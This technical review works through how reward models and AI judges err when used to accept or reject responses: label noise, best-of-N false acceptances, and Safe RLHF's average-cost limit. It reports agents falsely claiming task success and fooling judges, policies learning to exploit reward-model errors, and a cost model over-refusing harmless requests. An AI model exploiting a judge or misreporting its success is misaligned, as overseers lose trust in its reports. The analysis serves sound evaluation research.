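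A developer can also move every score at once by changing how often rejections appear in the training data. The last section gave one example. The general formula comes from the economists Charles Manski and Steven Lerman, and Rho and Lee apply it to reward models. Let Q(i) be the share of the original records in which labellers chose option i, and let H(i) be the share after resampling. Option 0 is the outside option. The reward model then learns

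R′(x, yᵢ) = R(x, yᵢ) + log(H(i)/Q(i)) − log(H(0)/Q(0)).

The formula follows from the score being the log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting everything. Resampling multiplies the number of records with each outcome by H/Q for that outcome. This multiplies the odds by a constant and so adds a constant to the log-odds.

Suppose labellers reject both responses in 20% of records and choose each response in 40%. The developer resamples the records so that each outcome makes up one third. This makes rejections 1.67 times as common and choices of each response 0.83 times as common, so the odds of choosing a given response over rejecting both halve, and every score falls by log 2, or 0.69. By our calculation, the sign rule now accepts a response only if at least 67% of labellers would accept it, instead of 50%.

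Removing rejections has the opposite effect. If the developer cuts them from 20% to 10% of records, every score rises by 0.81. The sign rule then accepts responses that as few as 31% of labellers would accept.

If the choice model holds, a developer who wrote down the original shares can undo the shift by subtracting it from every score.

That repair fails if the developer balances each topic separately and keeps only the overall shares of the three outcomes. For example, labellers might reject both responses in 50% of records about medicine but 10% of those about poetry. After the developer makes the three outcomes equally common within each topic, scores for medical answers rise by 0.69 and scores for poems fall by 1.5. The sign rule then accepts too many medical answers and rejects too many poems, and no single correction fixes both.

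Rho and Lee point out that the original share of rejections measures how good the policy is. If labellers reject most of its responses, the developer should improve the policy, for instance by training it further on good examples. If they reject very few, Rho and Lee suggest that a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons may be enough. That advice suits ranking better than it suits the sign rule. Rejections determine where zero falls on the reward scale, so a developer who has few of them and wants to use the sign rule needs to collect more data.

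### Noise in the test labels

To measure t and f, Rho and Lee turn the labellers' choices into accept or reject labels:

1. If the labeller chose a response, that response gets the label "acceptable", and the other responses in the record drop out of the test.
2. If the labeller rejected everything, every response in the record gets the label "unacceptable".

The table shows what happens if 1,000 labellers judge the two answers about the South African president. It uses the choice counts that the outside-option formula predicted in the last section.

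| | Labelled acceptable | Labelled unacceptable | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa answer (R = 0.5) | 507 | 307 | 186 |
| Zuma answer (R = −0.5) | 186 | 307 | 507 |

A perfect reward model accepts the Ramaphosa answer and rejects the Zuma answer. By the majority standard, its false-acceptance rate is 0% and its true-acceptance rate is 100%. But 307 of the 614 "unacceptable" labels belong to the Ramaphosa answer, so by our own calculation the test would give it a false-acceptance rate of 50% and a true-acceptance rate of 73% (507/693).

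These labels record what one labeller did, and labellers disagree most about responses near zero. Under the choice model, a response that stays in the test gets the label "acceptable" with probability

exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(Rᵢ)) = σ(Rᵢ).

The scores of the other responses cancel out of this formula. At R = 1 the probability is 73%, so a perfect reward model's verdicts differ from 27% of the labels. This falls to 12% at R = 2 and 5% at R = 3.

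In Rho and Lee's experiment with film reviews, the true reward was always between −1 and 1, so a perfect reward model would have disagreed with at least 27% of labels made this way. They could avoid the problem by checking verdicts against the sentiment classifier's score, which was the true reward by design, but a test with human labellers has no such score to check against.

Whether a response stays in the test depends on the response it is paired with. If two paired responses have true rewards of 2 and 1, the labellers' choices produce 755 labels for the better response and 335 for the other. Most labellers would accept the second response, but it often drops out because it lost to a better one. A response with a true reward of 1 stays in the test 34% of the time when paired with a response whose true reward is 2, and 91% of the time when the other response's true reward is −1. Two tests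 that use the same responses in different pairs can therefore give different error rates for the same reward model.

An operator can prevent responses from dropping out by showing each one alone, and can reduce noise by asking several people. If labellers judge independently, the majority verdict of five is wrong 12% of the time at R = 1, compared with 27% for a single labeller. More labellers don't help with mistakes that most of them share. If most labellers overlook an invented date and the reward model has learned from people like them, the test counts the model's mistake as a correct verdict.

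### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The cost model in *Safe RLHF* gives positive scores to harmful responses. Its test data was cleaner because every response had its own safety label and none was left out for losing a comparison. Dai and colleagues collected new data and trained a new cost model in each of three rounds. They also trained a "unified" cost model on a balanced mix of data from all the rounds. The table gives each model's accuracy on test data.

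| Cost model | Correct safe or unsafe verdict | Correct ranking of a pair by harm |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 95.62% | 74.47% |
| Round 2 | 84.54% | 76.07% |
| Round 3 | 85.88% | 74.17% |
| Unified | 85.83% | 70.44% |

The accuracy of the verdicts fell by 11 percentage points after the first round while the accuracy of the rankings rose slightly, so a developer who tracked only ranking accuracy would have missed the fall. The later responses may have been harder to classify, because from the second round on the researchers added prompts from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers.

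Rankings are harder to get right partly because people disagree about them. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety 66.53% of the time. We calculate that, on a question with two answers, this limits a model to matching one person's answer about 79% of the time, because two people who each give the usual answer 79% of the time agree in 0.79² + 0.21² of cases, or about 67%. All the verdict accuracies in the table are above 79%, so the agreement rate presumably applies to the comparisons and not the safe or unsafe labels. If so, the ranking accuracies of 70% to 76% are close to the highest possible.

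A verdict accuracy of 85.83% doesn't determine the false-acceptance rate, f. It means about 142 errors in 1,000 responses, but these could be harmful responses that the cost model passed, harmless ones that it rejected, or a mix. If 500 of the 1,000 responses are harmful, f could be anywhere from 0% to 28%, and if only 200 are, it could be as high as 71%.

The share of harmful responses also changes as the policy improves. On Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, it fell from 53.08% before the first round to 2.45% after the third. At 2.45%, a reward model that accepted every response would be right 97.55% of the time, but its false-acceptance rate would be 100%. A report on a reward model should therefore give t and f separately.

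### Whether comparisons can make a harmless response look harmful

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the loss used to train this cost model can misplace zero. One part of the loss comes from comparisons between responses, and the other from labels that mark each response safe or unsafe. When both responses in a pair are harmless, the comparison part still raises the cost of the less safe one. K responses to a prompt produce K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, so they expect the comparisons to outweigh the labels as K grows.

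In their example, a very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9. A second response is also harmless but slightly less safe, and every comparison records this. With N comparisons and K labels, the cost C of the second response adds this amount to the loss:

−N log σ(C + 0.9) − K log σ(−C).

Raising C makes the comparison part smaller but the label part larger. If N is about twice K, their sum is smallest when C is 0.1. Five responses give exactly this ratio, since they produce ten comparisons and five labels. At C = 0.1, the cost model would classify the second response as harmful, even though its label is "harmless".

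Dai and colleagues' published loss instead averages the comparison terms and the label terms over the same pairs, and each pair contributes one comparison and the labels of both responses. A response's label is therefore counted once for every comparison the response appears in, however many responses there are. For example, a response that appears in four pairs has its label counted four times.

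With equal numbers of labels and comparisons, the sum in the example is smallest at C = −0.45, so the harmless response is still judged safe. When C is zero, each label pushes it down with a strength of 0.5, and each comparison pushes it up with a strength of σ(−0.9), or 0.29. The upward push would stay below 0.5 for any negative cost of the safer response, not only −0.9.

The example also fixes the safer response's cost at −0.9, although training can change it. Costs of −20 for the safer response and −10 for the other would satisfy the comparison and both labels almost perfectly, whatever the ratio of comparisons to labels. In practice, training stops before costs spread that far, and labels contradict each other, so comparisons may still push some borderline responses above zero. The objection would be stronger if a developer counted each label only once, because the least safe of five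 harmless responses would then have four comparisons pushing its cost up and one label pulling it down.

Pandit and colleagues add a second example, in which the cost model correctly scores a harmless response at −0.92 and a harmful one at 2.61 but still receives a loss of about 12. Their calculation puts the harmless response where Dai and colleagues put the more harmful one. With the two in the right order, we calculate a loss of 0.44, so this example doesn't show that the loss penalizes correct scores.

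### Verdicts that follow the wording

Even so, this cost model rejects harmless responses, which is a problem. Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. They then generated responses to 1,000 prompts with each of two policies, one trained by Dai and colleagues' method and one by their own. Both cost models judged all the responses, and human experts checked the ones the models accepted.

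| Policy | Cost model | Accepted | Safe according to experts | Unsafe according to experts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 94 | 86 | 8 | 91% |
| Earlier | New | 786 | 714 | 72 | 91% |
| New | Earlier | 230 | 217 | 13 | 94% |
| New | New | 898 | 842 | 56 | 94% |

The two cost models have nearly the same precision, but they make very different errors. The experts confirmed that at least 714 of the earlier policy's 1,000 responses were safe. The earlier cost model accepted only 86 safe ones, so its true-acceptance rate was at most 12%. The new cost model accepted 72 of at most 286 unsafe responses, so its false-acceptance rate was at least 25%. The earlier cost model's false-acceptance rate was at most 11%, by the same reasoning. We calculated these limits from the counts in the table.

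Besides the loss, Pandit and colleagues point to the earlier cost model's sensitivity to alarming words as a cause of errors. A user asked how a character in a novel could realistically pick a lock. One response said this was impossible without a lockpick and advised calling a locksmith or waiting. The model gave it a cost of 0.80, which counts as unsafe.

They also used XSTest, a public benchmark of 450 prompts that tests whether a system can tell harmful requests from harmless ones with alarming words. On responses from the earlier policy, the earlier cost model scored 0.07, the new one 0.91 and the human judges 0.89. But the new cost model differed in both its training data and its loss, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from dropping the comparisons. The researchers also used a strict labelling standard, counting any information that could help someone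 do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intention.

Wording can also make a judge too lenient. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 vision-language models, which can read both text and images, as judges of agents that carry out computer tasks such as editing a file or using a website. Each judge received a record of the agent's screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, and had to decide whether the agent had completed the task. These judges give their verdicts directly instead of through the sign of a score, but they can make the same two errors.

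The test contained 1,019 runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, by agents from four families of models. The agents succeeded in 43% of the runs. Three people labelled each run independently and two senior reviewers examined their disagreements, so the labels are much less noisy than a single person's choice. The annotators counted even a correct answer as a failure unless the agent had found or checked it in the environment. The judges' instructions included the same rule, so a difference in the stated standard doesn't explain their errors.

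The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. They were especially likely to accept a failed run when the agent declared the task finished, because they relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. On a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52% of the time. The leading judges did better on the full set, so an operator who tested them only on typical runs would underestimate how often they err on difficult ones.

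Sun and colleagues considered only a few judges accurate enough to trust, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but these cost too much for the millions of verdicts that large-scale training needs. The researchers therefore trained two smaller judges on nearly 100,000 examples, with a second stage of training that focused on runs in which the agent wrongly claims success. On the harder set, the smaller judges came closest to the accuracy of the reliable ones, at one thirtieth to one sixtieth of the cost.

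## How picking the highest score multiplies false acceptances

The false-acceptance rate f applies to a single response. Best-of-N picks from N responses, so the reward model has N chances to score an unacceptable response above zero. Even if this error is rare on single responses, it can be common among the responses that users see.

### When no response is acceptable

Suppose the policy never learned who the South African president is and can't produce an acceptable answer. Every acceptance is then a false acceptance. The reward model rejects one response with probability 1 − f, so it rejects N independently generated responses with probability (1 − f)^N. The highest score is above zero whenever at least one score is. Best-of-N followed by the sign rule therefore ends in a false acceptance with probability

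1 − (1 − f)^N.

| False-acceptance rate f | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 28% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 81% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They replaced 20% of the reference answers in a set of maths problems with "0", so that a check against the reference would accept wrong answers to those problems. The policy produced a response matching the false reference 4.3% of the time with two responses per problem, and 28.1% of the time with 16. By our calculation, a 2.2% chance of a match per response would give 4.3% with two responses and 30% with 16.

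The f in the formula is the value for a particular prompt. Using an average over many prompts exaggerates how fast the probability of a false acceptance grows with N. If f is 10% on half of the prompts and zero on the other half, the average is 5%, but the probability of a false acceptance at N = 32 is 48% instead of the 81% in the table. Errors that raise all the scores for one prompt cause this kind of gap because they concentrate false acceptances on a few prompts.

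### When a few responses are acceptable

Rho and Lee extend the argument to hard prompts, where the share p of acceptable responses is small but not zero. They split the calculation by K, the number of acceptable responses among the N. Write e(k, N) for the probability of a false acceptance when k of the N responses are acceptable. Then

P(false acceptance) = Σ P(K = k) × e(k, N),

where K follows a binomial distribution and the sum runs from k = 0 to N.

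Their main step holds k fixed and adds one unacceptable response. If the highest-scoring response was already a false acceptance, the new response either leaves it in place or replaces it with another false acceptance that scores higher. So e(k, N) cannot fall as N grows, whatever the distribution of the reward model's errors.

But the next response might be acceptable. We can rearrange their equation to separate the two possibilities:

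change in probability from N to N + 1 = (1 − p) × gain − p × loss.

The gain is the average increase in e when the new response is unacceptable, and the loss is the average decrease when it is acceptable. This equation is also exact. Rho and Lee argue that the negative part is negligible because p is small, and conclude that false acceptances become more likely as N increases.

This last step is an approximation that requires not only a small p but also a small Np, the expected number of acceptable responses. The gain shrinks as N grows, because once the reward model has accepted one unacceptable response, accepting another makes no difference. For any p above zero, a large enough N can make the gain smaller than p times the loss. Rho and Lee initially limit the claim to cases where N is not large enough, but they omit that condition from their conclusion.

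### When more responses help again

The probability does fall again if the reward model ranks responses well enough. Suppose acceptable responses always outscore unacceptable ones and always score above zero. A false acceptance then requires that none of the N responses is acceptable and that the reward model accepts at least one of them:

(1 − p)^N × [1 − (1 − f)^N].

The table shows our own calculation for p = 1% and f = 5%. Rounding keeps some rows from adding to exactly 100%.

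| N | False acceptance | Acceptable response returned | All responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| 8 | 31% | 8% | 61% |
| 35 | 59% | 30% | 12% |
| 100 | 36% | 63% | under 1% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% | under 1% |

The probability of a false acceptance peaks near N = 35 and returns to about 5% at N = 300. On a harder prompt, with p = 0.1%, it peaks at 91% near N = 77 and returns to 5% at about N = 3,000. If p is above 49%, the probability falls as soon as N increases from 1.

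Precision, the share of accepted responses that are acceptable, keeps rising as N grows, from 17% at N = 1 to 34% at N = 35. An operator who watched only precision would miss that the chance of giving the user an unacceptable response rises twelvefold over the same range.

The later fall depends on how the system chooses among accepted responses. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for a system that picks one of them at random. Each response passes with probability

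a = tp + f(1 − p),

where t is the true-acceptance rate. The system returns an acceptable response with probability

(tp/a) × [1 − (1 − a)^N].

The bracket is the probability that at least one response passes, and tp/a is the precision. More responses bring the bracket closer to 1 but leave the precision unchanged, so the probability of success can't exceed the precision. The same limit applies to a system that stops at the first accepted response.

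If 1% of responses are correct (p) and the reward model accepts 5% of incorrect responses (f) and 100% of correct ones (t), its precision is 17%. The probability of a false acceptance therefore rises as more responses are sampled, levelling off at 83%. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a quick way to calculate the precision, which is to multiply the odds that a response is correct by t/f. Here, multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 20 gives 20 to 99, or 17%.

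At N = 300, the same f leads to a false acceptance 5% of the time if the scores rank responses perfectly, and 83% of the time if the system ignores differences between scores above zero.

### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested how often best-of-N ends in a false acceptance, using simulated labellers:

1. They trained Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model, on 10,000 positive film reviews from the IMDB dataset. The model saw the first 21 tokens, or word pieces, of each review and learned to write the rest.
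2. They gave this policy the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and generated two continuations for each.
3. For each pair, a simulated labeller chose one continuation or the outside option, based on the sentiment classifier's scores plus random noise.
4. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and kept the other 2,000 for evaluation.

They then ran best-of-N on the openings of held-out reviews. False acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. The mean true reward also rose, reaching 0.486 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both can rise because the mean includes the many prompts for which best-of-N found a better response. The counts at N = 32 were as follows.

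| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Winner is acceptable | 1,539 | 74 |
| Winner is unacceptable | 210 | 177 |

These counts add up to 2,000, although the paper gives the number of test prompts as 1,000. If 2,000 is right, false acceptances rose from 5.2% to 10.5% of prompts. If the policy couldn't produce an acceptable response to any prompt, the formula for that case would predict a rise from 5.2% to 82%. The actual rise was much smaller because most prompts weren't hard. At N = 32, the highest-scoring response was acceptable for 81% of prompts.

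Rho and Lee present the result as evidence about hard prompts, but they didn't restrict this test to hard prompts or report them separately. The rise is consistent with their argument and may come mostly from a minority of hard prompts, but we can't tell from the totals.

The reward model accepted 210 of the 387 unacceptable winners, or 54%. This is far higher than the false-acceptance rate for single responses, because best-of-N had already selected these 387 for their high scores. An operator who measured f on single responses would therefore underestimate the errors among winners.

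The "ground truth" in this experiment was itself a learned model, a sentiment classifier developed for Twitter posts. A review counted as acceptable if the classifier gave it more than a 50% probability of being positive. Some of the 210 false acceptances may be positive reviews that the classifier misclassified. The reward model was also trained on the classifier's scores, so it may have learned some of the same mistakes. A review that both models wrongly rate as positive counts as a correct acceptance, and a larger N gives the policy more chances to produce one. The experiment shows that the two models disagreed more often about accepted winners as N grew, but not how often people would have found those winners unacceptable.

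### Errors at the top of the score range

As N grows, the winner comes from an ever smaller slice of the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that at N = 64 about half of all winners come from the top 1%. They write the average true reward of the winner as

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. Here Q(u) is the average true reward of responses whose score is at quantile u, so Q(0.99) describes responses at the 99th percentile. The factor N u^(N−1) gives more weight to high values of u as N increases.

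If true reward is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other, V(N) is the probability that the winner is acceptable. As N grows, V(N) approaches the value of Q at the top of the score range. False acceptances therefore disappear only if nearly all of the highest-scoring responses are acceptable, which is hard to tell from an overall error rate.

The earlier case, with p = 1% and f = 5%, assumed perfect ranking. If one response in 1,000 is instead unacceptable but contains something, perhaps an invented citation, that gives it a higher score than any acceptable response, f rises only from 5% to 5.1%. By our calculation, the probability of a false acceptance still peaks at about 60%, but then falls only to 28%, near N = 240, before rising to 95% at N = 3,000.

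Ordinary noise can also prevent the fall. A very high score can come from a good response or from a large error, and which is more likely depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose acceptable responses have a true reward of 1, unacceptable ones have −1, and the reward model adds a random error. The table shows our calculation of how many times more likely an acceptable response is than an unacceptable one to receive each score.

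| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 55 | 22,000 | over 10^17 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 9.0 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

With normal errors, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence that the response is good. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger past a certain score. With Student's t errors, which are extreme more often, a very high score is almost no evidence of quality.

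Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for best-of-N when true reward has an upper limit and the errors don't depend on true reward. As N grows, the winner's average true reward approaches the best possible value if the errors are normal and levels off below it if they are Laplace. If the errors are heavy-tailed, such as Student's t, the winner's average true reward returns to that of a randomly chosen response.

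On a hard prompt, false acceptances can be almost as likely when the winner's true reward levels off as when it returns to the average. If p is 1%, multiplying the odds of 1 to 99 by 7.4 gives a response with a very high score a 7% chance of being acceptable. The probability of a false acceptance therefore approaches 93% as responses are added, even though adding them never lowers the winner's average true reward.

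Even normally distributed errors can lead to bad picks if their size depends on response quality. If the reward model's scores vary most for the worst responses, those responses can get most of the highest scores. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations where this made best-of-N performance decline, the reward model still ranked pairs of responses correctly 83% of the time.

They also looked for such declines in real data from 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the short Python problems of MBPP+, responses with scores in the top eighth were correct less often than average. The largest drop was for InternLM2-7B, whose selected responses were 17 percentage points less likely to be correct at N = 32 than at N = 1.

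The rarity of outright declines doesn't show that false acceptances were rare. The researchers measured the average correctness of winning responses, which can level off or keep rising while false acceptances increase. Sampling 32 responses per prompt also reveals little about a flaw that affects one response in 1,000. Gui and colleagues show that a problem confined to the highest-scoring fraction δ of responses has little effect until N approaches 1/δ.

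Selection can fall far short even when the policy produces correct answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 128 maths problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they used majority voting or a reward model to choose a final answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

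The result also depends on the task. Iyengar used a score that combines many weak judges to select among answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The top-scoring answer was correct for 86% to 93% of the competition maths problems in MATH-500, but for only about 43% of the difficult science questions in GPQA.

### How many attempts are worth making

If a wrong answer does harm, the best number of attempts can be small even when computation is free. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied systems that generate programs until one passes a set of tests. It used the original tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, to accept or reject programs, and the more thorough tests of HumanEval+ to determine which programs were correct.

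In one experiment, each model generated 200 programs per problem. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests carried a penalty of between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

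The share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests rose with the number of attempts. This happened because the policy solved easy problems within a few attempts, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts. The tests didn't become less accurate.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of problem, using figures observed for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of problems are easy and the rest are hard. The policy solves easy problems in 87% of attempts and hard ones in 13%. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. We used these figures to calculate what happens at each attempt if all the earlier ones failed the tests.

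| Attempt | Problem is easy | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 58% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose more gradually, and more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm.

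Stroebl and colleagues also found that passing programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. But Iyengar found that, among wrong programs, those from stronger models were more likely to pass, with f ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so a larger share of its passing programs can be correct even though its f is higher.

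Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern in maths, this time with human judgements. They grouped problems by how many attempts the policy needed before a response passed an automatic check. Human experts and two language models then judged a random sample of the passing responses. The table shows the share that each found wrong.

| Attempts needed | Human experts | DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-IT |
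|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The table shows that a pass after many failures deserves less trust than an early one. It doesn't show that extra attempts make the answers to any one problem worse, because the groups contain different problems.

Rao and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model in which the check accepts every correct response and a fixed share f of wrong ones. If one response in N passes, the share of passing responses that are wrong is (N − 1) × f/(1 − f) under this model. In the experts' judgements, this share also rises with N, but by less than the model predicts. A share of 28% at two attempts would imply more than 100% at five. The value of f probably differs between problems, or the true pass rate isn't exactly 1/N.

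Operators with labelled responses can estimate when to stop adding more responses. An additional response changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner, so Gui and colleagues estimate how much each addition would change the winner's average true reward. They recommend stopping at the first N where the estimated change is zero or negative. They prove that the winner's average true reward can't change direction more often as N grows than true reward does as the score rises, so this rule finds the best N if true reward rises with the score up to some point and then falls. They warn against using the estimate for N larger than the number of labelled responses per prompt.

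Limits on N were chosen using half of the data and tested on the other half. Compared with always using N = 32, the limits raised correctness by 0.9 percentage points on average over the 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points over the six where the highest scores were unreliable.

Whether this rule controls false acceptances depends on what "true reward" counts. In the perfect-ranking example with p = 1% and f = 5%, every additional response makes an acceptable winner more likely, so a rule based on correctness alone never stops, even as false acceptances rise to 59%. If a false acceptance instead counts as −1, an acceptable response as 1 and no response as 0, the average value is about −0.04 at N = 1, −0.29 at N = 35 and 0.90 at N = 300. The value falls before it rises, so stopping at the first decrease would also miss the best choice. On such a prompt, an operator should either generate hundreds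 of responses or return none.

### Asking the same judge again

Checking the winner several times would greatly reduce false acceptances if a judge's errors were independent from call to call. In Aksu's formula, each independent check multiplies the odds that the response is correct by t/f. With p = 1% and t/f = 20, an accepted response has a 17% chance of being correct after one check and an 80% chance after two.

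But a judge that wrongly accepts a response once is likely to accept it again. Iyengar models this by giving each response its own probability of being accepted on each call. The table shows our own calculation for three judges that each accept about 20% of unacceptable responses in a single call.

| Chance that one call accepts an unacceptable response | Accepted by one call | Accepted by most of nine calls |
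|---|---|---|
| 20% for every response | 20% | 2% |
| 100% for a fifth of responses, 0% for the rest | 20% | 20% |
| 70% for a quarter of responses, about 3% for the rest | 20% | 23% |

A majority vote makes the judge's usual verdict on a response more likely. If the judge accepts some unacceptable responses more than half the time, a majority vote of nine calls will accept those responses more often than one call does. This can still be worthwhile if the vote also accepts many acceptable responses that one call would reject. Iyengar shows that, with many candidates, extra calls lower the precision of acceptance on a prompt exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

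He tested this with eight language-model judges, sending each call to one of them at random. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using a majority vote of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The share of problems for which the system returned a correct answer barely changed, by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

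On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The system returned a correct answer 1.2 percentage points more often with four candidates per question, and 4.8 points more often with 64. The judges' errors on these questions were less consistent, so a majority vote could correct some of them.

A reward model is close to the second row of the table, because it gives nearly the same score each time it scores the same response. Scoring a response again can therefore change the verdict only if the score is very close to zero. A different judge can help, but only with errors that it doesn't share with the reward model. In the maths experiment by Rao and colleagues, the experts found that 49% of the responses that passed after five to eight attempts were wrong, while Qwen2.5-72B-IT judged 12.6% of them wrong. Most of the errors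 that passed the automatic check would therefore have passed this second judge too.

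## Training a model to pass the reward model's test

Best-of-N chooses among the policy's responses without changing the policy. Developers can also train the policy on the reward model's scores or verdicts, so that it produces accepted responses more often. Training also makes wrongly accepted responses more common, because it rewards them in the same way.

The policy in the first section wrote 600 acceptable and 400 unacceptable responses. The reward model accepted 540 of the acceptable ones and 80 of the unacceptable ones. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every accepted response, relative to every rejected one, by the same factor. The table shows our own calculation of the result.

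| Factor | Responses accepted | Acceptable share p | False-acceptance rate f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 62% | 60% | 20% | 87% |
| 10 | 94% | 83% | 71% | 87% |
| 100 | 99% | 87% | 96% | 87% |

The policy improves, but f, the share of unacceptable responses that the reward model accepts, rises from 20% to 96% even though the reward model stays the same. This happens because training removes the unacceptable responses that the reward model rejects and keeps the ones it accepts. An operator who measured f before training therefore can't rely on that figure afterwards.

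This example is mild because training treats all accepted responses alike, which leaves precision unchanged. Precision can fall if training favours the highest-scoring responses and many of those are unacceptable.

### How Safe RLHF penalises harm

*Safe RLHF* trains a policy to be helpful while limiting its scores from the cost model, which gives positive scores to unsafe responses. Dai and colleagues started from a strict goal, which was to maximise the average helpfulness score subject to

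C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the policy can write.

Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this for every possible response. They therefore replaced it with a limit on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0.

The average cost must not exceed −d, where the developer chooses d. This limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

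A multiplier, λ, sets how heavily training penalises cost. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores their helpfulness, and the cost model scores their harmfulness.
3. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise helpfulness, with weight 1/(1 + λ), and to lower cost, with weight λ/(1 + λ). A further penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the model that began the round.
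4. The algorithm compares a moving average of the costs with the limit. It raises λ if the average is too high and lowers λ if the average is below the limit.

The update in the last step is

new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × (average cost + d)),

where α controls the speed of adjustment. In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. An average cost 2 above the limit would then raise λ by about 2% in one update.

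Dai and colleagues compared an adjustable multiplier on cost with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the policy less than the adjustable multiplier.

### A safe average with unsafe responses

The limit on the average cost doesn't limit the share of unsafe responses. If the cost model scores 70% of a policy's responses at −5 and 30% at +5, the average is −2. The policy meets the first-round limit of 0, even though the cost model classifies 30% of its responses as unsafe.

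The model fails the later limit of −3, but it could meet that limit without writing fewer unsafe responses. If the cost of its safe responses fell from −5 to −8, the average cost would be −4.1. Even if costs could not go below −10, an average of −3 would allow almost 70% of responses to have costs slightly above zero.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". They trained Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF and lowered its average cost to −6.92, but 23% of its responses still had a positive cost. In another experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer.

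The same thing happens outside language models. In a simulated navigation task in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), one training method averaged a cost of 19 per run, within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139.

### What the human labels show

Despite this weakness in the constraint, Safe RLHF reduced the share of responses that crowdworkers labeled harmful from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after three rounds. The evaluation prompts included some written for each of the 14 harm categories, some from public datasets and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming.

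The final model was more helpful than the starting model, so it didn't achieve this by refusing everything. In human comparisons, its Elo rating for helpfulness was 364 points higher. By the standard Elo formula, people would find its response more helpful about 89% of the time.

Besides applying the constraint, Dai and colleagues red-teamed the latest model between rounds and retrained the cost model on newly labelled responses. This helps with the problem in the first table because the new cost model can learn from harmful responses that the old one accepted. The fall to 2.45% is therefore evidence for the whole cycle of attacking, labelling and retraining, and doesn't show how much the constraint contributed.

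Dai and colleagues also scored the responses with their unified cost model, but those scores are weaker evidence than the human labels. Suppose the training data contain few examples of dangerous medical advice in a reassuring tone, and the cost model accepts such advice. The policy then learns to give it more often. The unified model learned from the same kind of data, so it may accept the advice too, whereas a person could still notice the danger. The unified model is also wrong in about 14% of its verdicts, which is too often to measure a harm rate of 2.45%.

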